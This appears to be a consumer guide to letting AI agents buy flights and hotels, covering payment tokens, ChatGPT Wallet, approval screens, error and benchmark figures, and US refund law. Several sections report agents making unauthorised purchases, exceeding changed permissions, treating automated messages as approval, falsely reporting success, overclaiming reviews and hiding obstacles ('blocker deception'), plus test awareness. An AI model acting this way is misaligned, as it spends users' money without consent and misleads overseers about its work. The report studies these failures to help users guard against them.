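A spending limit should apply to the total spent on a task. A $900 limit on all flight purchases combined would stop the agent from buying the $860 flights twice, which a $900 limit on each purchase would allow.

If the limit is only an instruction, the agent has to remember it and read the bill correctly, but a payment company can enforce it whatever the agent does. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical standard for purchases by agents, describes a payment token that replaces the customer's card details and works only once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. If the couple's token had a $1,600 maximum, the hotel couldn't use it to charge $1,734, and the agent couldn't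 pay with it again after a page hung. The agent could still use it to pay for a non-refundable room, because the token doesn't restrict the terms of sale.

### Buying the hotel with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced the company's payment feature for agents on 13 November. OpenAI built Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it works inside dots. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes the purchase process. For the San Diego hotel, it would work like this:

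1. The couple add a card to Wallet once.
2. Their dot finds a room and prepares the purchase.
3. Wallet asks them to review the items, the total and the selected card.
4. One of them approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what they authorised the agent to buy.
5. The payment network provides a token with its own card number, security code and expiration date.
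6. The dot pays with the token, and the charge goes to the couple's real card. Neither the hotel nor the dot receives the real card details.

The security check is good evidence that the cardholder approved the purchase, but it can't show that they read the order. For a hotel booking, the cardholder needs to see more than the items, total and card before approving. If the item reads "king room, seven nights, $1,480", the couple could approve the non-refundable rate with no sign that it was wrong.

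Wallet preserves the card's protections for eligible disputes. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of a defective item. A good room booked for the wrong week is a harder case. The record of approval could make it difficult for the couple to argue that they never authorised the charge, so the card company may not correct the mistake.

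The tokens work with existing checkouts, but the seller's fraud checks can still reject an approved payment. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that some websites may block agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases, causing declines or cancellations. A cancellation is worse than an immediate decline if the traveller has already stopped looking for a room.

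At launch, Wallet was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who were at least 18 and had an eligible US-issued card. OpenAI isn't taking a share of purchases for now, according to a CNBC report that Constantin cites.

OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting limits such as a maximum amount, a purchase category or a time period. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) quotes the company as expecting users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within such limits. Biometric checks and records of authorisation would remain.

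Under that plan, the couple would approve a set of rules instead of a particular room. A rule that allowed up to $1,600 on travel before the end of December would permit a booking for the wrong dates, in the wrong city or at a non-refundable rate. To replace a review of the order, the rules would need to include the conditions in the couple's detailed request, and some part of the system other than the agent would have to check that the order met them.

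### What Anthropic, Google and the card networks provide

In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI described broader controls than Wallet had at launch. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, users would be able to set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent could pay and decide which purchases needed approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. The companies didn't yet know exactly what this would look like for users. OpenAI had scaled back an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, after it struggled to attract users.

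Wallet is also the first product to use American Express's system for agent purchases, according to Newsroom America. The card networks supply tokens for Wallet and process the payments. They can confirm that a customer authorised a $1,480 charge, but have no obvious way to know that the customer wanted a refundable room.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, deals more directly with what the user has authorised. When the user is present, they sign a digital record of the exact cart and price. When they won't be present, they sign their conditions in advance, and the agent can buy only if an offer meets them. These advance conditions are similar to the delegation OpenAI plans. A signed cart would also help if a site added breakfast after approval, because the new total wouldn't match the record.

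Anthropic put its main control in the agent itself. In the Chrome extension it introduced in August 2025, Claude asked users for approval before high-risk actions such as purchases, and users could grant or withdraw its access to individual sites. Both designs are more than a year old, so it is worth checking a product's current settings before choosing it.

The difference matters when an agent doesn't ask for approval. If approval depends on the model, the agent can complete the purchase using a card the seller has saved. Wallet withholds the payment token until the user passes the security check, but the agent can still pay without it by signing in to an account where the seller has stored a card. Before handing over the San Diego booking, the couple should remove saved cards from any account the agent can use.

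### How often agents ask first

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures for its first browser agent. For OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests resembling those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

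- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It removed email labels in bulk by mistake, in two separate runs.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

Only the last of these was a purchase. Five serious errors in 100 requests are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent, so the result is a rough guide even to Operator's own error rate.

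OpenAI then measured confirmation recall, which is how often the agent asked for approval when it was needed. Operator averaged 92 percent on 607 tasks in 20 categories. OpenAI repeated the test on a later version of Operator built on its o3 model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for the product that followed in July.

| Agent | Asked when it should have | Asked before financial transactions |
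|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | No separate figure |
| Operator with o3, 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% |

The small differences in the middle column mean little. The card for ChatGPT agent lists the two Operator versions at 90.8 and 92.1 percent, a little below their original scores. OpenAI also considers 91.0 percent an underestimate, because the test wrongly counted many successful confirmations as failures.

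The perfect scores for financial transactions are more encouraging for a hotel buyer, but how much they show depends on how many transactions OpenAI tested. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly, each category had about 30. As with 30 successful bookings, an agent that asked for approval in all 30 cases could still fail to ask almost 10 percent of the time.

Recall also does not penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent and be almost useless. To detect both missed and unnecessary questions, a tester would also need to report how many of the agent's questions the user had already answered.

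OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. That seems optimistic, because if Operator asked for confirmation 92 percent of the time, users would have had to catch about 98 percent of the mistakes it showed them to reach 90 percent.

### The 2026 figures

The closest equivalent for current models is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports how often agents made unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tests deliberately included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, though every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must pause for the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

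| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Astra was far safer than the older models without the policy, but Terra did almost as well when given the policy. On this test, clear rules about when to ask improved safety nearly as much as a new generation of model, and they are much cheaper for a developer to add.

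OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so the 4.3 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary hotel bookings. It also isn't comparable to the 8 or 9 percent of cases in which the 2025 agents failed to ask, because an agent can fail to ask and still do what the user wanted. The figures do show that written rules don't prevent every unauthorised purchase, even with a strong model.

An agent can also treat permission for one task as covering the next. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits on its authority often changed without the user saying so. Dots exceeded those limits in 8.6 percent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent with ten. None of these violations was severe, and dots passed all 17 tests in which permission changed explicitly during a task. The couple booking the San Diego trip would be safer if they stated that approving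 the hotel doesn't approve the flights.

An agent may also treat another message as approval. The same system card reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Astra attempted difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Sometimes its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. A hotel purchase is a very different task, but in both cases the harness should accept approval only through a control that the user operates, such as Wallet's fingerprint check, and never infer it from text in the conversation.

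Users can cause the same problem by telling an agent never to ask for approval. OpenAI's testers tried this with dots, and the company strengthened its confirmation policy after the first round of tests. A customer who wants full automation may therefore still get questions, which is annoying but reasonable if the agent is about to spend $1,500.

### What the approval screen must show

The couple can catch only the mistakes that the screen reveals. For the hotel, it would need at least these details:

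| Detail | Correct entry | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Monday 3 May to Monday 10 May 2027, seven nights | A stay that starts on 4 May |
| Names | Both travellers, spelled as in their documents | A misspelled or missing guest |
| Total | $1,566, including taxes and fees payable at the hotel | A low room rate with a large fee at check-in |
| Refund terms | Full refund to the card until 30 April | A non-refundable rate, or a refund only as credit |
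| Extras | None | A breakfast that the site selected in advance |
| Seller | The name of the company taking the payment | A travel agency with its own cancellation rules |

The refund entry needs a deadline and a form of payment, because the word "refundable" leaves both open.

If the agent writes the summary from memory, it may repeat its own mistake, like the WebStep agent that claimed a dress had a warranty without scrolling down to check. The harness could instead copy the details from the seller's last page and show them beside the couple's original conditions. The couple could then see "refund until 30 April" next to "non-refundable" without needing to remember what they asked for.

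The approval should also apply only to the order on the screen. If the price, dates or terms change before payment, the agent should ask again. A small allowance, such as $5 for rounding or a change in the exchange rate, would prevent some unnecessary questions.

### People who approve without reading

A complete screen helps only if the user looks at it, and research on ordinary web use gives some reason to doubt that users will, especially where terms are concerned. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A link to the hotel's cancellation policy would probably not help the couple much, so the approval screen itself has to show the cancellation deadline.

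The design of a screen can greatly affect whether people stop or continue. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser security warnings. People continued past about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. The two browsers also had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still, many people did stop, contrary to the common view that everyone clicks through every warning.

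Neither study involved an AI agent. Users may pay more attention to a $1,566 charge than to a software licence, but they may pay less attention once an agent has been right twenty times. The recall figures don't show whether users notice errors, because they record only whether the agent asked for approval.

People miss things even when they are paying attention. SusBench participants missed some pre-selected options, and graders in the study by Rosset and colleagues missed some failed runs. A traveller on a phone, with a fare about to expire, is unlikely to be more careful than a paid grader.

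On sensitive sites such as email, Operator's "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, according to the Operator system card. This makes it more likely that someone is present, but a person can keep a page open without reading it.

A more active check might work better than a single "Approve" button. For example, users could have to choose the last date for a free refund from three options. Those few extra seconds would be tedious for a $12 lunch but reasonable for a holiday, and users who chose the wrong date would know to look again. Researchers could test the check by planting an error in some orders and counting how many users approve them.

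### What a review is worth

Suppose 4 percent of an agent's bookings are wrong, and each wrong booking costs the customer an average of $400. The expected loss is

0.04 × $400 = $16 per booking.

If the customer reviews every order and catches 80 percent of the errors, the expected loss per booking falls by $12.80, to $3.20. A two-minute review saves $6.40 a minute, which is more than most people earn.

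These numbers are hypothetical, and the result depends on both the agent and the customer. More generally,

saving = error rate × cost of an error × share of orders the agent asks about × share the customer reads × share of errors a careful reader catches.

| Change to the example | Saving per booking |
|---|---|
| None: the agent always asks and the customer always reads | $12.80 |
| The agent asks only 92% of the time | $11.78 |
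| A careful reader catches only half the errors | $8.00 |
| The customer reads only one order in four | $3.20 |
| The agent's error rate falls to 0.5% | $1.60 |

Raising confirmation recall from 92 to 100 percent adds only about a dollar, while getting the customer to read every order instead of one in four adds $9.60. For this customer, a clearer approval screen would be worth much more than an agent that asked for approval slightly more often.

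Waiting for approval can also cost money. If delays raised the couple's fare by $25 each in more than about a quarter of bookings, the added cost would outweigh the $12.80 saving. An agent can reduce that risk by checking everything else first and asking for approval when the order is ready to submit.

The best policy also depends on the size of the purchase. Reviewing a $15 lunch order saves at most a few cents on average when the error rate is 0.5 percent, even if every mistake wastes the whole price. A spending limit and a list of permitted restaurants would be enough for most people. For a $1,480 room that the couple couldn't cancel, the same review would save up to $5.92 on average, and it would spare a few customers a very large loss. They should review that order even if the agent has never made a mistake for them.

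## Checking that the booking exists and correcting a wrong one

A careful review before payment can't show that the purchase went through, because the agent still has to send the order and the seller has to accept it. The user then usually gets a message such as "Your hotel is booked". The same model that filled in the form writes this message, relying on the same pages. If the model mistook a saved cart for a reservation, the message will repeat the mistake.

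### How often agents report success wrongly

When a website malfunctions, agents often declare a task finished when it has failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested agents on websites with recoverable faults added. Depending on the agent, 54 to 85 percent of the runs declared finished had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a copy of Amazon, and when the site falsely reported success, it stopped without checking the order's status.

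An agent can declare a run finished to report a problem as well as to claim success. But when a required change was missing, the agent's final reasoning contained a word such as "saved" or "submitted" about 77 percent of the time. Declaring fewer runs finished didn't make agents more accurate. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65 percent of their runs finished, and more than half of those had failed.

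These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary bookings because the tests included planted faults. *CURA* (2026) proposes a separate monitor for agents and gives results for two agents on a benchmark of 361 computer tasks.

| | Agent using Qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were correct | 80.7% | 44.9% |
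| Reports of failure | 0 | 142 |

The Qwen agent's claims were right more often, but they added almost no information beyond its overall success rate of 80.3 percent, because it also claimed completion in 64 of its 71 failed runs. UI-TARS reported many of its failures, but it also reported failure in at least 12 runs where it had solved the task. A false report of failure is risky too, because the user may book the same room again.

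On longer tasks, agents also fail to report work they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing files left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs had a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. A hotel agent could similarly claim to have compared every refundable rate after opening only a few.

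Agents sometimes make false claims because they treat completing a step as proof of the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that assured its user a program should "start normally", although its test hadn't used the program's actual services. A browser agent makes the same mistake if it treats a click on "Pay now" as proof of a reservation. The researchers classified 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims they collected as overstated success, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents overstate success.

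A small experiment suggests that agents report obvious faults much more often than subtle ones. An independent developer ran Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b 20 times each on four simple web tasks. Neither model reported a failure in any of the 160 runs, but 91 runs ended with a false report of success. The developer then broke the session halfway through a login task, and Mistral reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs because the sign-in page had visibly returned.

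A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, made a subtler mistake on the same task. It signed in, clicked "Logout", and then cited the "Login" link as evidence that it had signed in. It falsely reported success in 34 of 89 runs. The experiment is too small to estimate error rates for travel, and nobody else has repeated it. Still, a non-refundable booking made by mistake may be harder to notice than an expired session, because it looks like a success.

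### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 left out

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This result doesn't show how often the omissions occur in travel bookings, or whether similar instructions would work as well there. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) also expects tests like these to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

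For the San Diego trip, the agent might book the hotel room without mentioning that it couldn't open the cancellation policy. The couple can ask it to list everything it couldn't do or confirm. If the agent answers honestly, the list would save them time, but an empty list wouldn't show that the booking was correct.

### Checking the San Diego booking

The couple should check the booking themselves in the sellers' records as soon as the agent reports it has finished. They should type in the airline's and hotel's web addresses or use their official apps, because a link from the agent could lead to another seller.

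| Check | Where to look | What they should find |
|---|---|---|
| Booking references | The airline's and hotel's own sites | Each reference opens an active booking |
| Tickets | The airline's booking page | A ticket number for each traveller |
| Names and contact details | Both bookings | Names that match their documents, and their own email address and phone number |
| Dates | Both bookings | Flights on 3 and 10 May 2027, and a seven-night stay between those dates |
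| Fare and refund terms | The full terms of each booking | A carry-on bag each, and a full hotel refund to their card until at least 30 April |
| Amount charged | The card account | $860 for the flights, and no more than the agreed $1,566 for the hotel |
| Duplicates | Booking lists, email and the card account | One flight booking and one room |

An airline can hold a reservation before it issues the tickets, so the couple should call the airline if no ticket numbers appear after a short wait. They should also call the hotel if they booked it through an online travel agency and the agency's reference doesn't work on the hotel's site.

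Card charges are useful evidence but easy to misread. Two charges of $430 may be one for each traveller, not a duplicate. A refundable hotel may charge nothing until the stay, so a missing charge doesn't mean the booking failed. If a second booking exists, the couple should compare the terms of both before cancelling either, because the duplicate may be the one with the correct rate.

Contact details are easy to overlook when checking a booking, but airlines send notices of itinerary changes to whatever address or number the agent entered. Airlines must notify customers of these changes promptly, according to eCFR's *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*.

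An airline can cancel even a genuine ticket later. United may cancel one that an unauthorised agent booked. An airline may also cancel a ticket that it sold at a mistaken fare, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*. An agent told to find the lowest price could easily choose such a fare. If the airline cancels a mistaken fare, it must refund the ticket and any optional services, and repay reasonable expenses that the customer incurred in reliance on the ticket, such as a non-refundable hotel. The couple should keep their receipts and check both bookings again before the hotel's refund deadline.

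### Correcting the flights

If the agent bought the wrong flights, the couple may have only 24 hours to cancel without penalty. They are booking well over a week ahead, so the US rule protects them if the airline offers free cancellation instead of a hold. The rule's wording doesn't distinguish between bookings made by people and by software. If the agent finished at 9:40 on Friday night, the couple would need to cancel by 9:40 on Saturday night to be sure of this protection, so checking the booking on Monday could be too late.

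The rule covers cancellation but not changes. Airlines don't have to move a ticket to another date or correct a misspelled name for free, according to the US Department of Transportation. The couple should first ask the airline to fix a misspelled name, because cancelling and rebooking could mean paying a higher fare.

If the date is wrong, the couple should look up the correct flights before cancelling anything. If the fare has risen from $430 to $455 per ticket, cancelling for free and rebooking would cost them an extra $50. Changing the tickets would cost the same if the airline charged only the fare difference, and more if it added a change fee. If they cancel first, though, the correct flights may sell out before they can buy them.

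When a refund is due for a credit card purchase, the airline must issue it within seven business days. It normally has to return the money by the original payment method and can't keep a processing fee. If it offers a voucher instead, the couple can refuse it.

These cancellation rights don't apply to tickets from online travel agencies, though an agency may offer similar terms. The couple should contact the agency first, because the airline may not be able to help much. This is a good reason to tell the AI agent to buy directly from an airline that permits it.

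US rules also prohibit airlines and ticket agents from preselecting paid extras. The couple therefore have a strong case for a refund if the site added a seat charge by default, but if the AI agent ticked the box, the seller can argue that they agreed to the charge. Complaints may now have less immediate force. Bloomberg Government's *US Aims to Ease Enforcement of Airline Consumer Protection Rules* (2026) reported in January that the Department of Transportation had proposed issuing warnings before pursuing penalties.

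### Correcting the hotel

The federal airline rule doesn't cover hotel rooms, so cancelling one usually depends on the rate's terms. But since July 2024, a California law, SB 644, has required hotels and booking services to allow free cancellation for at least 24 hours after confirmation if the customer books at least 72 hours before check-in. The couple could therefore cancel even a non-refundable San Diego room if they noticed the mistake that day.

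After the first day, the couple would have to rely on the refund deadline or the hotel's goodwill. A hotel may agree to change the dates or switch them to a refundable rate for the difference in price, but it doesn't have to. They should get any agreement in writing. If they cancel, they should save the cancellation number and check that the refund reaches their card.

### Card disputes and who bears the loss

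When an authorised agent makes a mistake, the customer will usually bear any loss that the seller's cancellation terms don't cover. The hotel may have supplied exactly what the agent ordered, and it had no way to know that the couple wanted something else.

US credit card rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Use by an agent that the couple gave access to their card fits this definition poorly. The rules also let cardholders dispute billing errors, such as a charge for a service that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

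| What happened | Chance of winning a card dispute |
|---|---|
| The airline charged twice for one booking | Good, because the second charge is a billing error |
| The hotel has no record of a room it charged for | Good, because it can't supply what it sold |
| A stranger used the card | Good, because the purchase was unauthorised |
| The agent made two real bookings | Uncertain, because the seller received two orders |
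| The couple approved a room for the wrong week | Poor, because they authorised that order |
| The agent paid without the approval it needed | Uncertain, because the couple had still given it access to the card |

The couple should contact the seller first and, if that fails, the card issuer soon afterwards. To keep their legal rights in a billing dispute, they must send the issuer written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. If they paid in December and discovered the problem at the hotel desk in May, they might have missed that deadline, although card networks sometimes allow longer.

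The company that provides the agent may owe the customer very little. OpenAI's general terms from December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. At $20 a month, the limit would be $240, far less than the $1,566 hotel bill, and the couple would still have to prove that OpenAI was liable. Newer terms or separate terms for Wallet may differ.

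The law is less settled when an agent exceeds its instructions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The Act dates from 1999, when such software mostly followed fixed rules. It doesn't clearly determine who should pay if the couple set a $1,600 limit and the agent spends $1,734.

The seller can argue that it never saw the limit and that the couple chose to use the agent. The couple can reply that they never agreed to the higher price. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case may help sellers hold customers to their agents' purchases, but the case was about access to a website, not responsibility for a wrong order.

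A dispute over a spending limit will depend heavily on what the couple can prove, so they should save their original request, any approval record, the agent's messages and the seller's terms on the day of purchase. If the payment system was supposed to enforce the $1,600 limit but let the larger charge through, they would have a stronger claim than if the limit was only an instruction to the agent.

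## How reliability changed between model generations

In July 2023, the best agent on WebArena completed about one task in seven. By June 2026, the best models completed about five in six on a test of using desktop software. The tests differ, so these figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but agents have clearly become much better at operating computers.

An agent's average success rate can rise because it completes tasks it never managed before or because it completes the same tasks more consistently. Agents can also improve by handling longer tasks. Consistency matters most to someone who needs a single booking to go right, but it is the improvement with the least evidence.

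### WebArena and OSWorld since 2023

When researchers introduced WebArena, a test on self-hosted websites, their best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.4 percent of the tasks, while people completed 78.2 percent. On OSWorld, which followed in April 2024 with tasks on a virtual desktop, the best agent completed 12.2 percent and people completed 72.4 percent.

Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator three months later. Operator's model scored 58.1 percent on WebArena. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored higher on WebArena than the latest version of Operator. The table shows the longer series of scores on OSWorld.

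| Model | Date | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | April 2024 | Original | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Original | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| Operator's model | January 2025 | Original | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Verified | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Verified | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Verified | 75.0% |
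| GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 | Verified | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | Verified | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Verified | 85.0% |

OSWorld-Verified uses repaired tasks and checkers, so part of the jump in scores after January 2025 may come from the repairs. R&D World (2026) compiled the last three scores from the developers' own publications. Developers choose their own harnesses, so a gap of a few points between two companies' models means little.

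Future Humanism (2026) described GPT-5.4 as the first general-purpose model to beat people at this kind of work, and concluded that agents had become "a practical workforce". The comparison is inexact because the human score dates from the original test. More importantly for anyone planning a purchase, GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5 percent of ClawBench's tasks.

By mid-2026, OSWorld-Verified no longer separated the best models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 85.4 percent and the newer Mythos 5 scored 85.0. WebArena has a similar weakness, because some of the remaining failures are errors by its checkers. Developers have since moved to a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, so it is difficult to follow progress from 2023 to the present on a single scale.

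### Online-Mind2Web and the claims of 90 percent

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90 percent on WebVoyager's live-site tasks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that most agents completed only about 30 percent of a new set of tasks.

WebVoyager's tasks were easy. A simple agent completed 51 percent of a sample of 100 by typing a query into Google, opening one of the results and looking for the answer, without doing anything else on the website. WebVoyager's automatic judge also accepted false statements in agents' final answers, which raised the scores further.

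To build the new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the researchers sampled 650 tasks from an older collection and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The simple search agent completed only 22 percent of a sample of these tasks.

The researchers gave each agent the address of the right website and told it not to use Google. At least two people graded every run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also built an LLM judge, WebJudge, and compared its grades with the human ones.

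| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with computer use | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Browser Use and Agent-E had apparently not improved on SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. But Claude's success rate almost doubled between versions 3.5 and 3.7, from 87 completed tasks to 169, with people grading both. This is strong evidence that Claude really improved within a few months, so the "illusion" in the paper's title doesn't apply to every agent.

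Scores also depend on which model acts as the judge. Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini as the judge lowered Operator's score by 13.5 points, which is more than the 5-point lead human graders gave Operator over Claude 3.7. If two leaderboard entries were scored by different judges, the difference in their scores could therefore be mistaken for an improvement between agent generations.

The agents struggled mainly with longer tasks. A task counted as easy if a person needed at most five steps, medium for six to ten, and hard for eleven or more. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4 percent of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1 percent. The average success rate across all six agents fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard.

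Operator was good at checking its work, and often reread the request and added filters it had missed. Even so, 57.7 percent of its errors involved filtering or sorting, and it frequently ignored or misapplied limits on numbers and dates. For the San Diego trip, such an agent might have searched for hotels in the wrong price range. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and some difficult tasks took up to 44 minutes.

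Scores have risen a great deal since then. In March 2026, OpenAI reported Online-Mind2Web scores of 92.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 70.9 percent for the agent in its Atlas browser. The improvement over Operator's 61.3 percent is too large to dismiss, but the comparison is approximate because OpenAI ran the test itself and Xue and colleagues replace tasks that go out of date.

The tasks exclude sites with strong protection against automated visitors, and each run starts on the right site. GPT-5.4's high score on these tasks and low score on ClawBench suggest that agents learned to search and filter on accessible sites well before they could reliably place orders.

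### Different models in the same harness

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) helps separate improvements in models from improvements in harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web using 12 models and two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The table combines the paper's results with those on HAL's page for *Browser-Use*.

| Model | Released | Browser-Use | SeeAct |
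|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 32.0% | 42.3% |

Out of 300 tasks, GPT-5 completed nine more than o3 in the Browser-Use harness and ten more in the SeeAct harness. Both models completed about 30 more tasks in SeeAct than in Browser-Use, but Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better in Browser-Use.

Newer models didn't always complete more tasks than older ones. In Browser-Use, GPT-4.1 completed 36.3 percent of the tasks, more than GPT-5, which came out four months later. Claude Sonnet 4 completed only five more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 38.3 percent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

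With the same harness, some newer models also scored lower than older ones on AssistantBench, a set of questions that require searching the web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.7 percent, while the newer Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3 percent, or 13.8 percent with more reasoning. A company that puts a new model into an old booking agent should therefore test the two together before assuming that the agent has improved.

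Costs varied even more than scores. Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost about $5.26 per Online-Mind2Web task, while GPT-5 in SeeAct cost about $0.57 and completed slightly more tasks.

One comparison suggests that models improved between 2024 and late 2025. SeeAct completed 30.7 percent of tasks in the tests by Xue and colleagues, and 42.3 percent when HAL ran it with GPT-5, though the grading may have differed. The newest models HAL has run on these tests are from August 2025, so its tables can't show how much the 2026 models gained.

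### Longer tasks on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks on a virtual desktop and allows up to 500 actions in each. It divides every task into weighted checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it passes all of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares three models under the same conditions, with five runs per task.

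| Model | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

These models complete most of a typical task but finish fewer than half of the tasks without a mistake. The share finished without a mistake, called the strict score, rose by 5.6 points, or about six tasks, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's safeguards may have lowered both models' scores, because a run scored zero if the safeguards intervened.

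OpenAI's models also improved. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, the average time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40.

The scores of 77.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 72.6 percent for Astra can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of the test. OpenAI used a subset of tasks that works without internet access, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading. Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent in OpenAI's comparison and 75.4 percent in Anthropic's, a gap as large as the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

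OpenAI's progress is probably due in part to its models getting better at locating controls on screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a particular control in a screenshot, Sol missed 23.1 percent of the targets and Astra missed 7.3 percent. This should help with small calendar cells, which Atlas had a lot of trouble with in 2025, but it won't help when an agent has misunderstood which date the traveller wants.

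Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that Astra can fill out forms and move between web pages "often at superhuman speed". OpenAI illustrated this with a staged video. It also reports that Astra completes Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol, but it updated the harness at the same time, so the speedup is not due to the model alone.

### Fewer harmful mistakes

An agent that fails without doing damage is much safer than one that buys the wrong thing. OpenAI tested this difference with computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, running its own models and Anthropic's in the same general harness. The table shows the share of bad outcomes without the extra protections OpenAI normally adds.

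| Older model | Bad outcomes | Newer model | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
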